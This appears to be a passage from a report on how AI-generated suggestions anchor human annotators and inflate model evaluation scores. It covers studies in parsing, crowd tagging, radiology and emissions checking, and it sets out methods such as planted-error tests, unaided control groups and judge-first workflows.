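Higher scores would be welcome if the corrected labels were more accurate, which the fifth student was assigned to test. The judges saw the competing answers in random order, without being told the source of each, and tended to prefer the human-based ones.

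| How often judges preferred the human-based label | Tag | Parent | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over corrections of Turbo's output | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| Over corrections of RBG's output | 57% | 61% | 58% |

All of these preferences except the 57% for tags were statistically significant, but they concern a small part of the text. The human-based labels and the corrections of Turbo's output gave different roles to 439 words. If the judges were always right, the corrections of Turbo's output were worse on 270 of these words and better on 169, a net loss of about 1.4% of all words. Turbo's measured accuracy on roles rose by 4.2 points, so the suggestions distorted the evaluation about three times as much as they damaged the labels.

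Most of the harm to label quality came from mistakes that only one parser made. When a reviewer had approved one parser's answer but the other parser and the human-based set both differed from it, judges preferred the human-based label 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had given the approved answer, judges split almost evenly on tags and roles and preferred the human-based parent 58% of the time. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that annotators review suggestions where several parsers agree and label everything else from scratch. With the Turbo and RBG parsers, annotators would label about 13% of words from scratch.

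The human-based annotations may have ranked higher partly because two people had worked on each of them and only one on each corrected parse. Marcus and colleagues compared single passes and found that correction gave more accurate tags, while Mikulová and colleagues found almost no difference in parsing. So it is unclear whether suggestions make linguistic labels worse for the same amount of labour. But the extra reader can't explain why each parser ranked first on the set corrected from its own output, because only one person had worked on each parse in those sets.

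Berzak and colleagues also measured agreement between people working without a parser. Two students annotated 300 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank from scratch, and a separate reviewer checked each version. The two versions agreed on 95.65% of tags. Taggers had for years scored higher than that, above 97%, against the Treebank's own tags. They may have done so by learning the original annotators' conventions. But those annotators had worked by correcting a tagger's output, so part of the difference could come from anchoring that has been in the Treebank since the early 1990s.

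### Crowdworkers and GPT-4's tags

The shift was far larger in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, where the task was more subjective and the annotators had less training. Their 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. On the New York excerpts they chose from 20 tags, such as "family and friends" as an influence on health decisions. The team showed GPT-4's tags in three formats:

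- a plain list of "suggested tags" under the excerpt
- the same list with a note that the tags came from AI
- highlighting on the answer form itself

A majority of workers chose a given GPT-4 tag 40% of the time when they worked unaided, and between 81% and 87% of the time when they saw suggestions in any of the three formats. Telling workers that the tags came from AI therefore did little to reduce the tags' influence. Highlighting increased unanimity the most. All five workers chose a given GPT-4 tag 38% of the time with highlighting, compared with 8% when they worked unaided.

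Majority voting can make the shift larger in the final label than it is for any one person. Suppose that each worker independently picks one of the model's tags 45% of the time when unaided and 70% of the time after seeing it suggested. A majority of five workers will then pick it 41% of the time when unaided and 84% of the time with the suggestion, so a 25-point shift in individuals becomes a 43-point shift in the final label. Projects use majority votes to cancel out individual mistakes, but voting reinforces a mistake that most voters picked up from the same suggestion.

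When the team repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, the result was similar to GPT-4's rise in F1 from 0.47 to 0.79. Llama scored 0.44 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels that it had helped to produce. The gains varied widely among tags. GPT-4's score on "health education and support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score on "discussion of post-pandemic future" stayed at 0.81, where the model and the unaided crowd had already been close. None of these figures is a model's true accuracy. The unaided labels are majority votes among crowdworkers whose agreement was low to moderate, and they surely contain mistakes of their own.

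Unlike Berzak's team, Schroeder and colleagues did not report how Llama scored on labels people made with GPT-4's help, or how GPT-4 scored on labels made with Llama's help. Their result therefore can't show how much the suggestions moved labels toward one model's own tags and how much toward tags the two models share. The shared part is probably substantial, since Llama's tags matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62, better than either model matched the unaided crowd.

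The suggestions could also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. Unaided workers found only 4 excerpts in which someone described basing a decision about vaccination on data, which made it the rarest of three personal motivations. With GPT-4's suggestions on the screen, workers found 19, which tied it for second. GPT-4 had applied this tag to 12 excerpts, according to a separate count in the same paper. If the two counts are comparable, workers applied the tag to at least seven excerpts where GPT-4 had not. Seeing the tag suggested for some excerpts may have led them to use it on others.

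These workers were no faster with suggestions. They took 54 seconds per excerpt from scratch and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's tags. The assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the longer times may not be due to the tags themselves. In the fastest assisted format, the tags would have saved time only if the extra question took more than 12 seconds.

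### Suggested topics

Suggestions can influence the categories before anyone starts labelling. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, studied four policy experts who drew up lists of topics and then assigned topics to text. Experts came up with 27 topics unaided and 12 with a language model's suggestions. The final list had 20 topics, 5 of which were missing from the model's list.

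The shorter list may just group the material more broadly, and with four people it is hard to separate the effect of the suggestions from personal habit. But if a topic is missing from the list, no one can use it as a label. Comparing assisted and unassisted labels later would not reveal that loss, because both groups would choose from the same incomplete list.

At the labelling stage, Choi and colleagues found much the same inflation as Schroeder's team. Experts working unaided gave 44.0% of the labels the model gave, while experts who saw its suggestions gave 71.4%. The share of the experts' labels that the model also gave rose from 57.7% without suggestions to 79.5% with them. Together, these figures give an F1 of about 0.50 without suggestions and 0.75 with them. The suggestions did save these experts time, though, raising their speed from 96 to 225 words per minute.

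### Whether the suggestions improve the labels

One argument for suggestions is that people miss things. A worker considering 20 tags for every excerpt will overlook some, and a suggestion that reminds her of one improves the labels and also raises the model's score. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), for instance, describes a language model that found examples of speaker attributes human annotators had overlooked.

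In some datasets the omissions are very large. Developers use MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, to test whether a model can match captions to images. The dataset treats each caption as correct for only one photograph, even when a caption, such as one about a man with a tennis racquet, would fit dozens. Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ECCV Caption*, had five models propose further matches and asked crowdworkers to check them. The workers accepted about half of the 43,200 pairs they saw, and the sampled captions ended up with roughly 8.5 times as many correct photographs as before.

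It is hard to argue that these labels got worse, but Chun and colleagues also found that they could change the ranking of image-matching models by changing which model proposed the candidates, because people never saw the matches that model missed. They used five dissimilar models to reduce this bias. A model's suggestions can therefore make a set of labels much more complete but less fair as a test of that model.

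Schroeder's data lack a blind comparison like the one Berzak's team ran. Researchers could mix the tags that appear only in the assisted labels with those that appear only in the unaided labels, and have experts on the conversations judge each one without knowing its origin. If the experts endorsed most of the added tags, the suggestions would mainly have corrected omissions, but if they rejected most of them, the crowd would mainly have adopted GPT-4's mistakes.

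A reference standard can serve the same purpose if it is independent of the annotations being evaluated. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, annotators who saw suggestions agreed with each other more than those who did not (0.67 against 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Both groups were about equally close to a consensus for each video (0.64 and 0.63), but this does not show that the suggestions biased no one, because the consensus combined all six annotations of the video, including the assisted ones and the one being evaluated. Any shift among assisted annotators would have shifted the consensus too, so the paper treats the result as descriptive only.

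Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against two reference standards. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without an AI classifier, in sessions four weeks apart. Assistance raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the labels of the public repository that supplied the images. But the classifier had been trained on the same repository's labels, so a student who accepted a suggestion that repeated one of the repository's errors would be scored as correct.

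A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the earlier labels or the AI's answers. They judged 23 of the 50 to be indeterminate. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with assistance, a gain that was not statistically significant in the main test.

The repository's labels also gave a small, non-significant gain on those same 27 images, so the panel's result does not show that the original improvement was false. Most of that improvement came from the indeterminate images, where seeing the AI's answer raised measured accuracy by 7.7 points, compared with 2.5 points elsewhere. The gain was not significant when Baltay and colleagues counted all the indeterminate images as healthy, or when they counted them all as diseased. The AI had moved students toward the repository's labels for borderline cases, which is an improvement only if those labels are correct.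 The panel's labels may be no more reliable, since its members agreed only slightly before discussion (a kappa of 0.18 on the five-grade scale).

A similar problem arises in radiotherapy, where doctors outline organs on scans. *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy* reports that oncologists from other institutions came closer to the original manual outlines when they started from a machine's version. Overlap rose from 0.76 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, and the median time fell from 82 minutes to 51. The machine's outlines may have corrected real errors, but if the machine was trained on outlines by the same doctors who drew the originals, overlap could also have risen because the oncologistsEditing its outlines kept those doctors' habits.

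### The cost of labelling twice

The full design takes a lot of annotation work. Berzak's 360 sentences required 1,800 separate jobs, while correcting one parser's output would have required 360. Schroeder's team collected seven sets of labels on 200 excerpts each, with five workers per excerpt, for a total of about 7,000 annotations. Using only one model, one format and one control group would still have required 2,000.

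Some projects save money by giving different items to the assisted and unassisted groups, which weakens the comparison considerably. At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference, a US government evaluation of search systems, assessors graded how well passages answered queries. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o discard passages it considered irrelevant, then showed assessors its grades for the remaining passages on some queries and hid them on others. For each query, the team ranked the search systems by the assessors' grades and again by the model's. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.62 with hidden grades and 0.72 with visible ones. The difference is consistent with anchoring, but it could also reflect the queries, which differed between the two conditions and which the assessors had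 picked themselves. The project had no budget for several people to grade the same queries.

The difference also disappeared when Upadhyay and colleagues averaged each system's scores over all queries before ranking (the correlation was 0.89 with hidden grades and 0.87 with visible ones). A correlation this high across all systems can still hide disagreement about the best ones, where it matters most. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) points out that, on the queries that people graded entirely by hand, the correlation with the model's ranking fell from 0.89 for all systems to 0.56 for the best 15.

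A better way to reduce the work is to label only a random sample of the items both ways. In the earlier example of 1,000 online comments, from-scratch labels match the model on 84% of items and assisted labels on 94%. If a second group labelled 200 of those comments from scratch, the team could measure the 10-point difference with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. At 40 seconds per comment, this would take a little over two hours. The team could also score its model on those 200 labels to avoid the inflated figure that assisted labels give. However, reliably detecting a 2-point difference would require labelling several thousand items both ways, with more annotators, because people differ in how readily they accept suggestions.

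Small comparisons can easily give false reassurance. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, oncologists accepted or rejected each organ outline in 96 pairs, where one outline was drawn by hand and the other was a machine's version edited by a doctor. They accepted only the edited outline in 8 pairs and only the manual one in 4, and gave both outlines the same verdict in the other 84. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39), but with only 12 pairs receiving different verdicts, a split of at least 10 to 2 was needed for significance.

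## Experiments that plant wrong suggestions

A good model is seldom wrong, and nobody knows in advance where its mistakes are, so ordinary annotation work rarely shows whether annotators catch them. Researchers can test this by planting wrong suggestions on items whose correct labels they already know.

### Imaginary bombs in real luggage

Aviation authorities were testing baggage screeners this way by the late 1990s. A system called Threat Image Projection puts a picture of a bomb or gun on the screener's X-ray display and records whether the screener reports it. In an early official description, *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999), the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the Federal Aviation Administration for giving too little guidance on running the program and choosing its settings, and for having no controls over the use of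 restricted passwords. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the agency's new scanners would insert fictional threats throughout a screener's shift.

Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and their employers would have almost nothing to measure. Rarity also makes people worse at finding them. A review of baggage-screening research, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, describes experiments in which people missed more targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, decide sooner that an image is clear, and look at fewer of the objects in it.

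Adding fake targets partly reverses this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters, with each target appearing in 10% of the displays. They then mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a target. In one experiment, 80% of the extra displays contained the same target, and detection of that target in the ordinary displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other target rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not significant. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a target that never appeared in the extra displays. The benefit did not depend on telling students what they had missed, so Becker and colleagues think it came mainly from making the target seem more common.

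Checking machine labels differs from looking for a letter on a screen. But as a model improves, its errors become rarer and annotators have more reason to stop looking early. If the results carry over, planting errors changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. Annotators who see a wrong suggestion on every third item will probably look harder than they would in ordinary work with one in thirty, so a test with many planted errors is likely to understate how many errors get through. Annotators may also become more vigilant only about the kinds of error that the team plants.

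Fakes can also be recognisable. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected into bags. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats, but that rate is weaker evidence of how well they would detect real threats if some of the projected ones are recognisable as fakes.

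### Building the test

For data annotation, the procedure has six steps.

1. Choose items with known labels, ideally ones on which several people agreed while working without suggestions.
2. Collect the model's real mistakes, sort them by kind and copy them in similar proportions. A made-up mistake may be much easier to spot than a real one.
3. Decide how many suggestions will be wrong and where they will fall, and randomise the order separately for each annotator. Record the order, since people may grow tired or suspicious as they go.
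4. Have a comparable group label the same items without suggestions. If the budget allows, show a third group the right suggestions for these items.
5. Count an error as accepted only if the final label matches the planted one. An annotator who replaces a wrong label with a different wrong label has made a mistake, but she hasn't followed the machine.
6. Afterwards, replace every label on a planted item with the known one, or leave those items out.

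Although the unaided group in step 4 is the easiest to skip, it is the most important to keep because it shows how many of the accepted errors people would have made anyway. The third group lets researchers compare right and wrong suggestions on the same items, so a difference can't be due to the wrong suggestions having appeared on harder items.

The scoring rule in step 5 matters when there are more than two possible labels. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors reading breast images, applies such a rule, counting an answer as automation bias only if the trainee's rating or treatment recommendation matches the AI's wrong suggestion.

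### Ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions

Beck and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this type, with 2,784 US participants from the crowdworking site Prolific. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. A sentence above each table gave the company's emissions for a certain year and category "according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. Experts had already established the correct figures, and the planted errors imitated ones that language models had made on the same kind of table.

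The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Beck and colleagues scored only the remaining seven, of which four were wrong and three were correct. They also varied whether participants who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee.

How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error.

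| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the rules in the instructions | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds by comparing the suggestion with the table. To catch the third, they had to understand the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. These rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen.

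On another table in the same experiment, 79% of participants rejected a correct AI suggestion, so the 31% does not prove that people defer to the AI when they are unsure. People who were deferring would have accepted the suggestion. To see why it was correct, participants had to know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. Many participants had probably misunderstood the rules on both tables and might have made the same mistakes without any suggestion. Beck and colleagues had no unaided group, which they list as a limitation, so they cannot separate misunderstanding from anchoring. The 31% also seems to come from a single table, because only two of the ten tables had very low accuracy and the other was the one with the correct suggestion. With nearly 2,800 participants, the figure is precise for that table, but it may not generalize to other rule violations.

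Whether the first three suggested figures were right or wrong made no measurable difference to how well people handled the next seven. People may have judged each table afresh, or arrived with firm opinions about AI that three examples could not change. Nobody told them whether the first three figures were right, so those who missed the errors had no reason to change their minds. The bonus had no effect on accuracy either. Only one person in ten could win it, and it was worth less than half the basic fee, but a larger bonus would not help people who didn't understand the rules.

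Having to type the correct figure made people less likely to reject a suggestion, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), but a regression that also accounts for age, sex, ethnicity, time spent and attitudes to AI showed no effect on accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that, where reluctance to reject suggestions is a problem, one group of people could judge the suggestions and another could fix the ones the first group rejects.

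Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their views on AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, and the pattern remained in the regression. Sceptics, however, rejected more correct suggestions.

Whether projects should hire sceptics depends on how often the suggestions are wrong. Suppose that a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 35% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% and rejects 25%. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, as in this experiment, the sceptic is slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%. If only one suggestion in ten is wrong, the sceptic's accuracy is 66% and the enthusiast's is 74%. These numbers are invented, but the reversal would happen with any pair of annotators who differ in this way. In the experiment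 itself, someone who rejected every figure in the seven scored tables without looking would have been right 57% of the time. The typing requirement might similarly do more good in an ordinary project, where most rejections it discourages would be mistakes.

### Radiologists, and why they need a baseline

An experiment on breast cancer screening found much higher error rates. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

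| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced reader therefore rated only two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow the AI when it overstated how suspicious an image was. The very experienced readers did better, but there were only five of them, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. Together they made 60 judgments on wrong suggestions.

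The radiologists saw a suggestion on the screen during every reading. If the wrong suggestions happened to fall on harder mammograms, some of the gap would have existed without them. Difficulty seems unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points, but its contribution can't be measured with this design. Every radiologist also saw ten correct suggestions at the start, so it is unclear whether those contributed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice and can't be applied directly to a product in use.

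A newer study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include unaided readings. Nine readers judged 20 cases with and without AI, which in some cases marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. In these false-alarm cases, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

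A baseline is needed to separate the AI's effect from the suspicion readers would have had anyway. Inexperienced readers expressed some suspicion in 77% of readings with the false alarm on the screen and in 37% without it, so the AI accounts for 40 percentage points. Very experienced readers were suspicious in 37% of readings with the false alarm, and the AI accounts for none of that. The exact numbers are uncertain because each of the three groups had only 30 readings, but the pattern by experience matches the one in mammography.

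Wrong suggestions can also cause people to miss disease. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the typical reader's detection rate for cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had marked nothing. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that at least some readers never properly examined the spot, rather than examining it and then deferring to the machine.

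### Clinicians who label medical notes

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) planted wrong suggestions in an annotation task. Eighteen medical students and recent graduates marked medical terms in hospital notes and linked each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. Each participant worked for about eight hours, far longer than in most such studies.

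In the first stage, some participants saw a list of ten candidate labels whenever they highlighted a term. For one group, the researchers removed the right label from the list for a quarter of the terms that had no exact match in the vocabulary. This group marked and labelled 53% of the affected terms correctly, compared with 76% for people who had the full list or no list.

In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the planted errors did more damage than the system's natural ones, partly because they came where people had learned to trust the system. People searched the vocabulary for a better label 17% of the time when the system's list contained the right one, and 82% of the time on terms the system really couldn't handle, so they had learned a good deal about its weaknesses. When the researchers had removed the right label from the list, people searched only 73% of the time, and some settled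 for a near miss, such as labelling "echo" as ultrasonography instead of echocardiogram. A model that fails in new places after an update could mislead people in the same way.

In the second stage, the system filled in both the term and its label for most annotators, and 15% of its labels were wrong. The typical annotator accepted 17% of the wrong labels. In a note about a persistent cough, ten annotators accepted "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as a mental trait. Flagging the system's less certain labels made no noticeable difference.

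Levy and colleagues also showed five annotators terms that should not have been marked, taken from the real output of two older programs. (The paper gives the number of terms as 21 in one place and 32 in another.) On average, these annotators kept a third of them. Some were plainly wrong, such as the non-medical word "sister" or a phrase that ran across two sentences. Nobody in the other groups marked any of the examples the paper lists, so it is hard to explain them as anything but anchoring.

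Annotators who saw suggestions also added fewer terms of their own. Of the terms that the system would have left unmarked, people with suggestions marked 58% and people without them marked 74%. The group without suggestions had only three members, but comparing each person with their own first-stage results shows the same pattern. The share of these terms that people marked fell by 12 percentage points among those given suggestions after the first stage and rose by 4 points among the others. In the exit survey, everyone who had received suggestions believed that the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find. Counting only accepted errors would have missed this loss, so a planted test should include missing labels as well as wrong ones.

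The annotators varied a lot. One accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another accepted 58%, although the first had performed below average in the earlier stage and the second above average. This appears to conflict with the radiology results, in which experience offered some protection. But everyone in this study was within a few years of medical school, and differences in skill among beginners may be a poor guide to the difference between a beginner and someone with 15 years of practice.

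People chose a label in about 5 seconds instead of 7 when a suggestion was right, but took an average of 5 seconds longer than unaided annotators when its label was wrong.

### How many errors to plant

Small tests give very imprecise results. If annotators accept 12 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The team can't tell whether its annotators miss most errors or catch most of them. With 120 of 200 accepted, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. These figures come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook one for small samples:

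interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted errors that annotators judged, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The formula assumes that the 200 judgments are independent, which they aren't if each person makes several. Someone who accepts one planted error is more likely to accept the next. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

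design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of planted errors per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 (no more alike than two strangers') to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative.

Beck and colleagues planned their experiment with a design effect of 1.25, based on earlier annotations of similar tables. At that value, 200 judgments give as much precision as 160 independent ones. But the wide spread among Levy's clinicians implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.1. If ten people who varied this much judged 20 planted errors each, the design effect would be 2.9, and their 200 judgments would give only as much precision as 69 independent ones. The interval would then run from 48% to 71%. Having forty people judge five errors each would lower the design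 effect to 1.4, but a project with ten trained annotators can't easily find thirty more.

If a test uses only four planted errors, adding annotators makes the results for those four more precise but doesn't show how people would respond to other errors.

Measuring over-reliance takes still more data, because the unaided error rate is also uncertain. Suppose 60% of 200 judgments are wrong with the planted suggestion and 50% of another 200 are wrong without it. The difference is 10 points, but its confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20. Even before allowing for the design effect, a team would need about 385 judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

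These numbers are a reason not to judge individual annotators on a handful of planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that, under EU rules, many airports do judge individual screeners on projected images, and those who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before working again. But an annotator who accepts 12 of 20 planted errors might easily be no worse than a colleague who accepts 8.

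### When the right answer is in doubt

A planted error counts as an error only if the reference standard is right. The correct figure can usually be found in a table of emissions, but the correct reading of a medical image is harder to establish. In the knee X-ray study by Baltay and colleagues, described earlier, AI assistance significantly improved the students' accuracy when they were scored against the repository's labels. The gain was not significant when they were scored against the labels of the expert panel, which found 23 of the 50 images indeterminate.

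Baltay and colleagues used a variation on planting. They left the classifier's output unchanged and chose 50 images so that it would be right on exactly 35, according to the repository. The 15 errors were eight missed cases of arthritis and seven false alarms. This design lets a team control the error rate while using the model's real mistakes, but it depends entirely on the labels that identify those mistakes.

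How careless the students appeared depended on which labels were used, even though their answers stayed the same. The table shows the share of wrong suggestions they accepted, calculated from the published counts.

| Reference standard | Images | Wrong suggestions | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 15 | 52% |
| Repository, without the indeterminate images | 27 | 7 | 44% |
| Panel, without the indeterminate images | 27 | 6 | 35% |
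| Panel, indeterminate images counted as healthy | 50 | 15 | 46% |
| Panel, indeterminate images counted as diseased | 50 | 20 | 52% |

The type of mistake changed even more. On the 27 clear images, every wrong suggestion that students accepted was a missed case of arthritis. If the indeterminate images count as healthy, 247 of the 354 accepted errors are false alarms, but if they count as diseased, all 533 accepted errors are missed cases. A team deciding which mistake to warn its annotators about would get opposite answers depending on how it counted the indeterminate images.

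Findings about individual differences were just as unstable. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the repository's labels, but the association reversed and was no longer significant when the panel's labels were used. Baltay and colleagues treat this as a warning about small studies and draw no conclusions about personality. The link between attitudes to AI and accuracy in the emissions experiment is better supported, since that experiment had many more participants and mostly checkable answers, but it also comes from comparing people who differ in other ways.

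The panel's labels are not obviously better than the repository's. Before discussion, its members agreed poorly even on the simpler question of whether a knee was healthy or diseased (kappa 0.38). Their grades were higher on average than the repository's, so they may simply have had a lower threshold. Images with identical sets of initial ratings sometimes received different final grades.

Planting errors only on items where independent experts agree makes the scoring fair, but it also makes the test easier, because annotators are likely to catch more errors on clear items than on borderline ones. The catch rate therefore applies only to clear items. On borderline items, a team can still measure the anchoring effect, because doing so doesn't require a reference standard.

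### Cost, deception and trust

Once a team has items with known labels, planting errors takes fairly little extra work. If the team wants 200 judgments on planted errors and makes one suggestion in ten wrong on purpose, annotators must review 2,000 suggestions, but the project needed 1,800 of those reviews anyway. At 48 seconds per item, the average for the last seven emissions tables, the planted items take just under three hours, and an unaided group adds about the same amount of time. A stand-alone experiment costs more. Beck and colleagues' experiment cost roughly £7,900 at the rates they paid, including the survey on attitudes and the bonuses but not Prolific's fees.

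Planted errors have to be removed after the test. If annotators accept 60% of the 200 planted errors and nobody removes them, 6% of the finished labels will be wrong because of the test. Accepted errors may also affect other labels, since an annotator may take a wrong label as an example of how to apply the guidelines. Test records also have to reach the people who need them. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office reported that airports had not been submitting all their results from projected threats to the national database, although the rules required it.

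Planting errors involves some deception, but the amount varies. Airport screeners know that fake threats exist and don't know which bags contain them. In the emissions and mammography experiments, by contrast, participants believed that an AI had produced suggestions that it had not. (Researchers who study preference rating sometimes go further and swap a rater's own recorded choice to see whether she notices.)

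*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) illustrates one way to handle the deception. After five days of conversations with a chatbot, 992 people listed alternative uses for a household object, and some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. The researchers told participants that their bonus depended on their performance, but paid everyone the full amount. An internal ethics board had approved the study, and afterwards the researchers explained its purpose and let people ask for their data to be deleted. Paying in full matters most when annotators depend on the income, because they would otherwise lose money over mistakes the researchers had set up.

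A commercial project that uses the same annotators for months can't explain everything afterwards and start again with new people. It can instead tell annotators at the outset that some suggestions will be deliberately wrong. They will then probably check more carefully, which improves the labels but lowers the measured error rate below what it would be without the announcement.

Planted errors may also make annotators trust a model less than its accuracy warrants. The evidence on this is mixed. Translators accepted fewer of GPT-4's highlights just after an attention check, as described earlier, but three wrong emissions figures in a row did not change how annotators treated the next seven. The emissions task covered only ten tables, though, and planting errors for a year could still lower trust. Lower trust does harm mainly when the model is good, because annotators who reject correct suggestions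 waste time and introduce mistakes.

Feedback could limit the damage from planted errors. Levy and colleagues propose alerting annotators whenever they accept one, and airport screeners already get an immediate message when they spot a projected threat. An annotator who gets an alert knows that the error was planted, not made by the model, so she doesn't learn a wrong rule from it. But alerts also train her, so her later results no longer show how she would work without them. A team that wants to measure how its annotators ordinarily behave should do so before turning the alerts on.

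## Experiments in which annotators judge before seeing the suggestion

In a judge-first workflow, the annotator records an answer, sees the model's suggestion and may then revise. Her first answer replaces a control group that labels from scratch, so a project can look for anchoring during ordinary work. Planting errors requires items with known labels and usually some deception, but this workflow requires neither. Judging first could also reduce anchoring, because the annotator gives her first answer before the suggestion can influence it. The suggestion can still influence her revised answer, and the experiments disagree about how much.

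### Three versions of the workflow

Projects that use this order differ in what happens after the first answer.

- Some keep the first answer as the final label and use the suggestion only to pick out items for someone else to check.
- Some show every suggestion and let the annotator change her answer.
- Some show the suggestion only when it differs from her answer.

*WhoSaidIt*, a project by the language-learning company Duolingo, used a protocol close to the first version. It labelled short sentences in 11 languages by what they imply about the speaker, such as being a parent or a vegetarian. One annotator per language labelled the sentences without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert then audited random labels and reviewed some of those on which the annotator and the model disagreed. In doubtful cases, the expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against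 it. The team chose this order to avoid anchoring but did not test whether it helped. A language model had also helped develop the annotators' detailed guidelines, so hiding its labels did not remove all of its influence.

Discarding the model's answers altogether would have had a cost. The project's older labels, which people had made in large batches, were usually right when they said an attribute was present, but for most attributes they missed many examples, often about half. (The sample behind these figures contained extra disagreements with a model, so the true share was probably lower.)

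Reviewing only the disagreements saves work, but it inflates the model's score even when the reviewer makes no mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, unaided annotators and the model disagree on 160. Suppose an expert reviews those 160 and gets every one right. The labels are now 97% accurate, but the 30 comments that both annotator and model got wrong remain, because the expert didn't review them. Scored against these labels, the model appears to be 93% accurate, although its true accuracy is 90%. Checking a random sample of the agreements, as Duolingo's audits could do, would give an estimate of the remaining errors.

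### What the two answers can show

If annotators answer both before and after seeing the suggestion, the project can see which labels changed, in which direction and by whom, something it cannot learn from a single assisted label. It can also score its model against the first answers to avoid the inflated accuracy that assisted labels give.

Annotators who have already committed to an answer may respond to a suggestion differently from those who see it straight away, so the number of revisions doesn't measure how strongly an ordinary pre-filled screen influences annotators. Annotators also learn from suggestions on earlier items, and their later "unaided" answers may drift toward the model's typical answers. Revealing the suggestions after a whole batch instead of after each item would reduce this drift.

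For numerical labels, the usual measure of revision is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (suggestion − first answer)

If an annotator first estimates 40, sees a suggestion of 70 and settles on 55, she has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the suggestion, so its weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the suggestion, 1 if she adopts it, negative if she moves away from it and above 1 if she overshoots it.

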